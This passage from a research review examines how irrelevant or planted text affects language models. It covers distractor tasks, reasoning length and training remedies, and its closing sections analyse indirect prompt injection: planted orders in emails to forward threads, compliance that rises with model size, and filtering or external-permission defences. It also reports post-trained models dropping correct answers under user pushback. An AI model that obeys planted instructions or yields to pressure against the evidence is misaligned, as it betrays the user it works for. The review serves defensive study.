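The later stages also change which questions are affected, with the pattern of gains and losses shifting most during midtraining and supervised fine-tuning. Midtraining used only about 0.1 trillion tokens, after 5.9 trillion of pretraining, but *Olmo 3* (2025) shows that it raised the 7B model's average maths score from 23.5 to 59.8. For Gemma, the correlation between the changes in the base model and those in its post-trained version (after all later training) was only 0.01, so a developer who tested the base model would learn almost nothing about which questions would go wrong in the released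 one.

The next table gives the figures for base and post-trained models, then the results of an experiment with different midtraining data. Scores are the average probability of the right answer, in percent.

| Model | Score without pseudo-words | Mean change with them | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, post-trained | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
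| gemma-4-12B, base | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B, post-trained | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B after 2 trillion tokens | 25.4 | −2.1 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| The same, plus question-answering data | 44.9 | −1.6 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| The same, plus maths, code and reasoning data | 43.1 | −1.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| The same, plus the final mixture | 47.4 | −2.1 | 6.9 | 22.1 |

Without the pseudo-words, post-training raised Qwen's score by only 1.3 points. With this irrelevant text added, the post-trained model scored 69.3, below the base model's 71.5. Gemma's result is harder to judge because its score rose by 20 points, leaving much more room for a drop.

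The Olmo rows show that a model can improve a great deal without becoming less stable. Maths, code and reasoning data added almost 18 points to the score, while worst-tail degradation fell slightly. Question-answering data brought a similar improvement but more instability. The final mixture balances the two kinds of data more evenly and was the least stable of all, which is hard to explain if the instability comes from question-answering data teaching a model to search the surrounding text for answers. Zhang and colleagues call these comparisons observational, and some of the differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

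These tests were also narrower than the ones on commercial models. They used 500 questions from MMLU, an older and easier multiple-choice exam, with only about 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words. The researchers supplied the words "Correct Answer:" and recorded the probability of the right letter, rather than having the models write out answers.

### More sensitive, or more certain?

Measuring probabilities creates a further problem, because post-training makes models much more certain of their answers. Yao and colleagues separate a model's certainty from how far a piece of text moves it. Let $p_0$ be the model's probabilities without the extra line, $p_s$ its probabilities with the line, $a$ its original answer and $x$ the option that the line names. The original answer's lead and the push from the line are

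$$\text{lead} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead} - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If the model gives its answer 90% and the named option 5%, the lead is 2.9, and a push of 2 doesn't change the answer. If it gives them 50% and 25%, the lead is 0.7, and the same push is enough to change the answer.

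Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's first-choice answer over its second choice by two to twenty, while accuracy mostly moved by a few points. Released models therefore switched answers less often than their base models when the prompt included a line such as "I think the answer is B", even though the push from such lines had not weakened. In the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, the gap in push between the strongest and weakest lines grew several-fold. The order of the lines hardly changed, and in 196 of 200 comparisons between two kinds of line, the same kind had the larger effect in the base model and its released version.

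If a model's preferences between answers and the effect of incidental content on those preferences grow in proportion, a probability-based measure of that effect can rise even though the model's top answers stay the same. Suppose pseudo-words lower the probability of the right answer to a two-option question from 60% to 40%, a change of 20 points. If every difference in log-probability were five times as large, the probability would fall from 88% to 12%, a change of about 77 points. In both cases, the model's top answer switches from right to wrong. The same scaling would nearly eliminate a drop from 90% to 80%, because both figures would become at least 99.9%.

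Gemma's results fit this pattern: after post-training, its instability rose by a quarter, but its worst-tail degradation rose by two-thirds. In Qwen, the two measures grew by more similar proportions. Some of the reported increase may therefore come from certainty rather than greater sensitivity to the text. Counting how often the top answer changes would help separate these two causes. Yao and colleagues tested older models with lines that name an option, so their findings may not carry over to pseudo-words.

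Post-training did make models more sensitive to users' objections. When a user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept the answer, while every post-trained version dropped it more often than its base model did. Yao and colleagues could examine each training stage in the OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 families, and there the effect was already present after supervised fine-tuning. A user's objection isn't incidental content, but the result shows that later training can make a model change its answer in response to text without making it better at judging how much weight the text deserves.

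### Reinforcement learning and a mislabelled table

The most direct evidence on checkable rewards comes from *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025; not the group behind the pseudo-word study). They compared two versions of the OLMo-2 7B model, one saved after DPO and the other after the reinforcement learning that followed. The distractors were unrelated tasks, such as a competition maths problem, planted in the prompt with an instruction to do them. These embedded instructions are much more forceful than a stray paragraph.

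The researchers write that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on clean prompts but made the model more vulnerable to the planted tasks. The caption of their table makes the same claim, but the column labels contradict it. These are the accuracies, in percent, under the labels as printed:

| Planted task | MATH, "with" | MATH, "without" | MMLU, "with" | MMLU, "without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
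| None | 30.3 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Arithmetic | 12.4 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| Code | 31.4 | 29.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Symbol matching | 19.5 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 4.7 |
| Competition maths | 17.4 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Logic puzzle | 13.8 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 0.9 |

Read literally, the results show that the model "with" reinforcement learning does slightly worse on clean prompts and better in all ten comparisons that include a planted task, which is the opposite of what the researchers conclude.

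The labels are very probably swapped. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives MATH scores of 30.3 for the DPO model and 32.5 for the final one, while the first row of the table has the same two scores reversed. The developer, Ai2, lists the same scores on its model page, *OLMo-2-1124-7B-DPO* (2024). Because the figures match exactly, the table's clean scores may have come from Ai2, in which case the match confirms the labels only for that row. The rest of the case depends on the researchers' description of their own results. As of January 2026, the public record of the paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues listed only the original October 2025 version, and no corrected version has been found since. Anyone citing the table should mention that its labels are probably swapped.

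With the labels swapped, average accuracy across the five planted tasks fell from 18.9% before reinforcement learning to 16.2% after it on MATH, and from 8.9% to 2.0% on MMLU. This extra loss is real but small compared with the accuracy both versions lost to the planted tasks. On MMLU, both dropped from about 50% to well below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because they were doing the planted task instead of answering the question. The MATH test has only 500 problems, so some of the differences on individual tasks could be chance, although accuracy was lower after reinforcement learning for all five.

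Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning makes a model persist with whatever task it has begun, including the wrong one. Another possible explanation is that the training rewarded this model for solving maths problems, and several of the planted tasks are maths problems or close to it. On MMLU, the difference between the versions was smallest for the code task. The experiment covers only one pair of models, so it can't establish that checkable rewards have this effect in general.

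### Influence and willingness to report

None of these experiments measures whether a model mentions content it was not asked about. The pseudo-words contained nothing worth reporting, so a model that became more easily disturbed by them could still volunteer information more often, less often or as often as before. A proper test would train copies of one model with different objectives and compare how often each copy mentions a signal it was not asked about. We know of no controlled test of this kind.

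The closest study is Han (2026), *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples of short Korean answers with almost no lists or headings. The median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then asked for guidance about securities and checked whether the answers included unprompted warnings set out in Korean industry rules, such as that investors can lose their principal.

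The base model gave 27.6% of the applicable warnings. After the style training it gave 6.1%, although that training did not target warnings. A later stage of fine-tuning raised this to 94.5%. For this stage, a model wrote answers under an instruction to include the warnings. Han removed the instruction before training on the answers that passed a check, so the fine-tuned model learned to give the warnings unprompted.

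Most of the initial drop seems to come from shorter answers. When Han asked both models for answers of a set length, the gap of about 22 points shrank to between three and five at 400 or 800 characters, and was indistinguishable from zero at 100 or 200. This fits Shin's finding that reports of the second danger nearly vanished when answers became short. But length isn't the only factor, because the model trained on warnings gave far more warnings than the base model at every length.

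Both training stages had the same objective, imitating example answers, but the first reduced the warnings and the second restored them because the content of the examples differed. This supports the argument that supervised fine-tuning has no fixed tendency for or against volunteering information.

However, the warnings in Han's study apply to any answer on the same topic, so the model could learn to add them without noticing anything unusual in the input. Han also didn't test a model fine-tuned on the original, longer answers, which would have shown the effect of fine-tuning by itself. Han's software didn't confirm which model had produced each set of responses, and Han reports that nobody can now verify it.

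*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a second side effect. The researchers trained models to speak as a person would, then gave them 40 messages from users in distress. Even with neutral training material, the share of replies that suggested seeking help fell by 33 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 in Qwen3-8B. It also fell by 10 points in a Gemma model, but that could be chance. The distress was in the user's message, so this is closer to a signal than Han's warnings are, but the distress was also the main subject of the conversation.

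Rewarding models for mentioning whatever is important might not be enough either, because models and people judge importance differently. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write summaries of different lengths and tracked which information remained as the summaries got shorter. The models largely kept the same information, but their choices matched human judgements of importance only weakly.

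Test questions would be easy to write. One fault that *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tries to detect is a model answering a logistical question while ignoring a risk the user mentioned in passing. Researchers could put similar questions to the Olmo-3 copies from each stage, and add matching questions without a risk to catch models that warn about everything.

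## Do longer reasoning and special training help models ignore distractions?

Zhang and colleagues ran their main pseudo-word tests with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and many let the user choose how much. Researchers have found that extra reasoning can help a model catch mistakes, but can also give it more chances to be distracted by irrelevant text.

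### A little reasoning steadies the answers

Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%, and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. On SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8% to 7.6%. Writing out the steps helps less when the model has recalled a fact incorrectly.

Raising GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning setting from none to low sharply reduced both measures, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation in either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that appeared when they added irrelevant text. When GPT-5.4 answered MMLU-Pro questions without reasoning, 62% of these errors were calculation slips. At high effort these slips largely disappeared, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. These error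 types suggest why more effort stopped helping. A few lines of working can prevent a calculation slip, but even long reasoning may not correct a misreading of the question.

Low reasoning effort also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions without pseudo-words from 81.2% to 87.9%. This probably explains some of the extra stability, since models change their answers more when their confidence is low. Reasoning averaged only about 130 tokens per question at low effort and 490 at high, so the finding that more reasoning adds little applies only to lengths of a few hundred tokens.

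### When longer reasoning goes with more errors

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning could make models do worse on some very easy counting questions, where the answer was always two. A prompt might start with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, and end with the question of how many fruits you have. The researchers put one to five distractors in between, either mathematical statements (about probabilities, for example) or snippets of Python code.

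Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractors and to about 80% with the code distractors. In many of the wrong attempts, the model considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and higher effort made it more accurate when the distractors were code. It had more trouble with trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. In one, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. At a fixed effort setting, o3 did better on such questions when they contained more distractors, probably because the birthday paradox became harder to recognise.

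Longer reasoning did no harm on Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, which each contained one irrelevant sentence. But Lee and colleagues report that on NoisyBench, longer answers were less accurate with hard distractors for every model and dataset they analyzed. Without distractors, the results were mixed. Longer answers did worse on the social bias test but better on Musique, a set of questions that combine several documents.

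Giving a model tools had a similar effect. An agent with search and calculation tools scored higher than the same model without them on clean inputs, but lower when the inputs contained distractors. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely on what their tools return and carry errors from one step into the next.

### Cause or symptom?

To study length, Lee and colleagues had each model answer every question five times, sorted each question's answers by length, and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Every question contributes one answer to each length group, so a few hard questions can't skew the comparison. But an answer can also be long because the model has already made a mistake.

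Suppose 80% of attempts go smoothly, take 1,000 tokens and are right 95% of the time. The other 20% get stuck and take 5,000 tokens. These are right 40% of the time, but would have been right only 20% of the time if the model had stopped at 1,000 tokens. The extra reasoning doubled the accuracy of the stuck attempts, but comparing long attempts with short ones would make it look harmful.

Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the amount of reasoning themselves. Gema and colleagues sorted attempts by length and, in separate tests, told models how much to reason. When DeepSeek-R1 was given five mathematical distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its attempts got longer in the sorted results. Accuracy did not fall like this when the model was told to reason more, so confusion probably caused the long attempts rather than resulting from them.

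Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods, which is good evidence that the request for longer reasoning caused some of its errors. But besides lengthening the reasoning, a request to "ultrathink" may suggest to the model that the question is harder than it looks.

Longer attempts can be worse even without distractors. Gema and colleagues also tested logic puzzles, the largest of which had no distracting clues. All three models they examined most closely did worse on their longer attempts, including on the largest puzzles. In their longest attempts, the models often tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed sound deductions. NoisyBench's result relies only on the sorting method, so it shows that long reasoning is a warning sign but not that shorter reasoning would have been more accurate.

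### Irrelevant text can also shorten reasoning

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays labelled as old data. All five reasoned less and scored lower when the plays came first.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | With Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | With Shakespeare |
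|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in reasoning of up to 74%, comes from Gemini 3 Flash on the science questions in GPQA, when the chat already contained another question and its answer. Its accuracy fell by less than one point. gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning on GPQA by 66% after reading Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell by 21 points. The size of the reduction is therefore a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy. In a more detailed test on 30 of the olympiad problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

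Most of the missing reasoning was the model checking its answers. On an easier set of maths problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 698 tokens with Shakespeare in the prompt and 797 without, but the reasoning after that point shrank by 36%. To see whether the plays were responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt and in 21% with none. It also gave identical reasoning its top confidence rating more often with the plays in the prompt (90.4% against 62.0%).

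Less checking explains only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers took reasoning written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, added "Wait, let's check everything again" and let the model continue. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed. Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and to 69.3% without them. One percentage point is only four problems here, but in both models checking raised accuracy more without the irrelevant text.

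### Does the kind of distractor explain the conflict?

Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer, and less accurately, when a distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output. Together with the Shakespeare results, this suggests that models spend time on text that looks useful and little on text that is plainly irrelevant. Qwen3-32B, for example, mentioned the plays only briefly in its reasoning.

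But distractors on the same subject as the problem don't always lengthen reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, Qwen3.5-27B used 15,465 reasoning tokens, slightly fewer than with the plays, and its accuracy was almost the same. The lemmas shared the problem's subject but weren't specifically related to it, whereas Lee and colleagues' hard distractors were mostly chosen or written to fit each question. This difference may explain why the lemmas didn't lengthen reasoning, though neither study tested that.

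The kind of distractor probably also affects whether more reasoning helps. A model can try to use probabilities and code in its calculations, but it can't do this with pseudo-words, so it can spend most of its reasoning on the question. The model matters too. When Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning with code distractors, Claude Opus 4 became less accurate and o3 more accurate. None of these studies tested the effect of distractor type directly by giving the same models pseudo-words and hard distractors at several fixed levels of effort.

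### What needless reasoning costs

The largest increases in token use come from planted tasks like those of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the mislabelled table. DeepSeek-R1 normally used 941 tokens on a multiple-choice question. With a competition maths problem planted in the prompt, it used 4,928, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to below 1%. A planted sum lowered accuracy as much, but the model used only 1,649 tokens. The largest increase was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on a test of following instructions, where a planted coding task raised the average from 2,110 tokens to 28,718.

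Models produce tokens one at a time, so response time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that last increase would turn a 21-second wait into nearly five minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much less affected, using at most 23% more tokens than usual on the multiple-choice questions.

Plainly irrelevant text can make answers cheaper by shortening the model's reasoning, but the added input also costs money. At the prices Rodionov and colleagues list for gpt-oss-120b, the Shakespeare text costs about 0.25 cents per problem and the shorter reasoning saves about 0.22 cents.

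### Prompting and filtering

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to take more care. Rodionov and colleagues asked for "absolute maximum" reasoning effort in the prompt, but adding Shakespeare's plays to the input still shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 51%, the same as under the original prompt. The accuracy loss from adding the plays shrank from 6.7 points to 3.9 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5.7 to 2.9 for Gemma, but grew from 9.8 to 12.1 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen's reasoning with the plays was slightly shorter under the new prompt, so longer reasoning can't explain its improvement.

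Lee and colleagues used a prompt designed to help models find and use information in large collections of documents. It changed the average scores of the two Qwen models by at most 2.2 points in either direction. The order of the text mattered more. Accuracy fell most when a random chat came after the question, so the researchers recommend putting the question last.

Worked examples can help when a model has trouble knowing which facts to use. Gema and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study was the best predictor, but the model relied more on sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. When the prompt included 16 example students with their grades, the model relied mainly on study hours however long it reasoned.

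Another approach is to filter the input before the model answers, but the filter then has to identify what is irrelevant. Lee and colleagues tested three methods in which a language model refines the prompt or builds up notes on how to do the task. None clearly improved the scores. The methods removed only some of the irrelevant material and sometimes removed information the task needed. This is a weak test of simple filtering because these methods are mainly meant to improve the instructions and notes a model works from. Gao and colleagues did raise accuracy by deleting passages, but they already knew which ones were distractors.

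### Training on distractors

Yang and colleagues used their GSM-DC generator to make both training and test problems. Models trained on problems with many distractors did better at every level of distraction than models trained on problems with few. Models trained on problems with two to seven reasoning steps were much less accurate on longer ones, so the researchers extended the training set to problems with up to 15 steps. They also tried a search method in which a second model scores partial solutions and the search continues from the best ones. This improved results by up to 6.29% on problems unlike those in training. Extra computation can therefore help when it is guided back to the relevant steps.

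Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model on examples preceded by Shakespeare or unrelated chats. The model's reasoning returned almost to normal length, but the added text still lowered its accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of chat, the original model reasoned for 1,611 tokens and scored 5.4 points below its score without the chat. The fine-tuned model reasoned for 2,606 tokens and scored 6.3 points below its own. With Shakespeare, fine-tuning reduced the loss slightly, from 3.1 points to 2.3.

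Zhang, Xu and colleagues got the largest gains by training models to ignore planted tasks. They inserted tasks into ordinary prompts, had three reasoning models respond, and used a judge model to identify which answers stayed on the original task. They fine-tuned models on about 5,100 on-task answers, then applied preference training (DPO) to 1,500 pairs. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on prompts with planted tasks.

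| Test | Before training | Preference training only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| MATH | 28.3% | 27.7% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| BFCL (using tools) | 31.5% | 31.5% | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| JudgeLM (judging answers) | 5.8% | 4.2% | 54.1% | 57.3% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. The model was still much less accurate than it was without planted tasks, when it scored 84.0% on MMLU-Redux and 94.4% on MATH. The first column is calculated from the gains the researchers report, and it differs slightly from their main results, which average about 20% on MATH across the five kinds of planted task. The gains are large either way, but they were much smaller for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which improved by nine points on MMLU-Redux and got slightly worse at judging answers.

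Fine-tuning had the opposite result in NoisyBench. Lee and colleagues trained models to give both the answer and the reference information that supports it, and the Qwen models' average scores fell by 29% to 41%. They attribute the drop to forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing skills. The drop may depend on how much training changes the model. Rodionov and colleagues used a training step size a tenth as large and saw no loss on clean questions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' models scored near zero on some tests before training, so they had little to lose there.

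*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) offers a reason to try reinforcement learning instead. It takes prompts that contain a distracting instruction and compares how well models predict a response that follows the instruction and one that ignores it. It measures this with perplexity, $e^{\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the same average loss per token as in pretraining, computed only over the response. All the models gave the response that ignored the instruction a lower perplexity, which means they gave its tokens a higher probability on average. Training might therefore only have to strengthen a preference the models already have. But perplexity averages over the whole response, so a model can still follow the distracting instruction if the first few words of that response are more likely.

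### Rewarding the right passage

Lee and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a judge gives each answer a reward $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more likely if it beat the group's average and less likely if it fell short:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If training rewards only correct answers, a correct guess earns as much as an answer based on the evidence. The researchers therefore added a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful passage in a marked part of the reasoning. Suppose two of three answers are correct, but only one of those identifies the passage. With the correctness reward alone, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, so training encourages both correct answers equally. If the second reward adds 1, the scores become 2, 1 and 0. The values of $A_i$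 are then about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, so training encourages only the answer that identifies the passage.

The next table gives the average scores, using the harmonic mean that NoisyBench uses throughout.

| Model | Added text | Untrained | Reward for correct answers | With passage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 38.1 | 44.6 (printed as 55.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 34.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
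| Qwen3-4B | Hard distractors | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chats | 23.0 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard distractors | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chats | 49.4 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard distractors | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

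The most impressive result in the paper by Lee and colleagues, a 55% gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, is almost certainly an error. The paper gives the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row as 55.5, but it is actually 44.6, which makes the gain 25%. The ordinary average of those scores, which the harmonic mean cannot exceed, is 51.0. The averages in the rows for the untrained model and the simpler reward are correct. The ICLR 2026 listing for the paper has a slightly different title and contains only the abstract, so it can't be used to check the figure.

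The passage reward still gave the best average in all nine comparisons. But the paper reports two sets of results for the untrained Qwen models, and they differ by more than many of the gains. In the main NoisyBench results, untrained Qwen3-4B scores 45.2 with random documents, slightly more than the trained model's 44.6. The evidence is better for the DeepSeek model, whose untrained averages agree across the two sets. However, most of its improvement with hard distractors came from the simpler reward.

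The passage reward did not reliably help on the tasks it seems best suited to. With random documents, Qwen3-4B's scores fell on two of the three sets of document questions, from 40.3 to 37.6 and from 73.8 to 72.4, and rose on the third, from 60.4 to 63.2. About three-quarters of the passage reward's advantage over the simpler reward came from one set of reasoning problems.

### How demanding were the tests?

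A remedy could score well on a distraction test merely by teaching a model to recognise one kind of distractor, or to ignore everything except the question. Testing with new kinds of distractor can rule out the first possibility, and testing with inputs where the model needs some of the surrounding text can rule out the second.

| Training remedy | New kinds of distractor in the test? | Would ignoring all surrounding text lower the score? |
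|---|---|---|
| Strong distractors in GSM-DC | No, the same generator made them | Yes, needed facts are mixed with the distractors |
| Fine-tuning with Shakespeare and chats | No, but some were twice as long | No |
| Fine-tuning plus preference training | No, the same five kinds of planted task | No |
| Reward for the helpful passage | No, the same three kinds from new sources | Yes, in the document questions |

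NoisyBench tested the prompting and filtering methods on the same document questions, but the maximum-effort prompt was tested only with text that a model could safely ignore. The model trained with the passage reward also improved on inputs without distractors.

None of these tests included information that the user hadn't asked about but would want to know, such as a changed payment account. Rewarding a model for identifying the passage that supports its answer gives it no credit for mentioning that change in the next passage. A remedy for distraction could therefore make a model less likely to report this kind of information without lowering any of the scores above.

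## When do models obey instructions embedded in the text they read?

Irrelevant text, such as Shakespeare's plays, can distract a model into giving a wrong answer, but a model that obeys an embedded instruction may send an email or change a file. Security researchers distinguish two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email, the output of a tool or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

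### Instructions and data in one sequence

When an assistant summarises an email thread, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails into a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but a standard model isn't built to treat the parts differently. It has to learn from training which markers introduce text it should obey.

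Individual words provide little evidence of whether a piece of text is an instruction the model should follow. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) compared collections of system prompts, which hold developers' instructions, with 50,000 user messages. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. The token for "forward" starts out as the same vector whether it comes from the user or an attacker, so the model has to use context to tell the two apart.

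Suppose an email thread contains an order to forward everything to an outside address. For the attack to succeed, the model must first read the order, which isn't certain when an agent chooses which files or pages to open. It must then treat the order as addressed to itself, rather than as part of the email's content, and act on it instead of or alongside the user's request. It must also be able to carry out the order, and the surrounding software must allow the email to be sent. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model is careful, that it never read the order, or that it lacked the skill to follow it.

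Models probably usually register planted instructions, since the probes in *Get my drift?* reliably found them in the models' activations.

### The argument that perfect separation is impossible

Pant and colleagues argue that no amount of training can guarantee protection against embedded instructions in models of the usual design. The argument applies when instructions and data pass through the same computation, nothing beyond an attacker's control keeps them apart, and that computation also determines whether the model refuses, uses tools or writes to memory.

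They then define a property that a secure model should have. Let $s$ be the trusted instructions, $u$ and $u'$ two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and $C$ the model's probabilities for those decisions. The property, which they call semantic-faithful control, is

$$u \equiv u' \implies C(s, u) = C(s, u')$$

If a model refuses a plain-English instruction in an email to forward the thread, it should also refuse the same instruction in another language or an unusual encoding.

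The argument starts with a limit on how well anything can recover the source of a piece of text from the model's vectors. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. With a distance of 0.98, even the best classifier gets 1% of cases wrong.

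To summarise emails, a model must attend to their text at the positions that determine its output, so untrusted text has to reach those positions. Whether the model follows instructions in the emails therefore depends on what it learned in training. But training covers a finite number of phrasings, and an attacker can put the same request in practically unlimited ways, so correct behaviour on the phrasings in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on others.

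This is a sound reason not to treat training as proof of security. But the last step of Pant and colleagues' proof goes from "the model cannot guarantee the same decision" to "the decision differs". That doesn't follow, because a model may handle new phrasings correctly even if nobody can prove in advance that it will.

Their property also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model would satisfy the equation perfectly if it obeyed every planted order, however the attacker phrased it. If a model instead ignored plain orders but refused to continue when it met strangely encoded ones, it would violate the equation without helping the attacker, so showing that the property fails would not establish that attacks succeed.

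The paper's measurements add little. Pant and colleagues compared the vectors that Llama-3.1-8B produced for 300 system prompts and 300 user messages. The distance between the two groups rose from 0.61 before the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 near the output. They interpret this as the model separating the two groups and then partly losing that separation. But their distance measure can take moderate values even for groups that don't overlap, and system prompts differ from user messages in subject and style as well as source.

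Pant and colleagues also tried five attacks on two small models. Both models refused all five, although the wording of their refusals changed. They cite better evidence from older attacks, in which adding a meaningless string to a harmful request made safety-trained models comply.

### Enforcing separation outside the model

The argument does not apply to designs that break one of its three conditions. A developer could process instructions and data in separate networks with a narrow connection between them, or block attention from one to the other at certain points. *ASIDE* makes a smaller change, giving instruction and data tokens different vectors from the first layer. An attacker cannot undo this difference by writing different text. Pant and colleagues count this as the kind of separation they recommend. However, the vectors only show where each token came from, and the model still has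 to learn not to obey the data.

The most practical option is to let a separate program decide what the model may do. The program might let an email assistant send messages only to addresses the user has typed. The planted order to forward the thread would then fail even if the model tried to obey it. The program could also check a claimed approval against a company's records, the kind of outside evidence that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument allows for.

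This protection applies only to actions the rules cover. An attacker who can't make the assistant send an email might still get it to put a false account number in its summary. Rules strict enough to prevent every misuse would also block some legitimate work.

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which attackers get a computer to run data as code because both sit in the same memory. Engineers took about three decades to contain those attacks by combining many partial protections. The researchers recommend that developers likewise assume some injections will succeed and limit what a compromised model can do.

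### Does ability make the problem worse?

A more capable model may be better at recognising an instruction planted in its input, but it is also better at carrying it out. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) found this greater ability to carry out planted instructions in models that write training material. In this method, a model reads part of a document, writes questions or requests about it and answers them, and another model trains on the results. The researchers put a short instruction in the middle of each passage and had a judge model count how often the answers followed it instead of the requested task.

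When the planted instruction forbade the task the model had been asked to do, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 followed it in 26% of cases, the 4-billion version in 74% and the 32-billion version in 95%. The smallest model kept to its original task mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction.

The increase with size appeared only in this kind of conflict. When a model could follow the planted instruction and still answer, all six models in the study did so at least 93% of the time. All six also obeyed instructions to refuse almost every time. Success varied for instructions to use a particular data format, but it did not rise steadily with model size. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed one instruction 56% of the time when it was written as a single line and 88% of the time when it was written as a paragraph.

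A crude defence worked well in this test. Deleting sentences and paragraphs that matched a list of suspicious words and patterns cut average compliance from 88% to 13% and removed almost no clean text. Using a language model to find the planted passages cut compliance only to 66%. However, the test used 17 fixed types of instruction, which favoured the word filter, and an attacker who knew the list could avoid its words and patterns.

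#### Agents that can do damage

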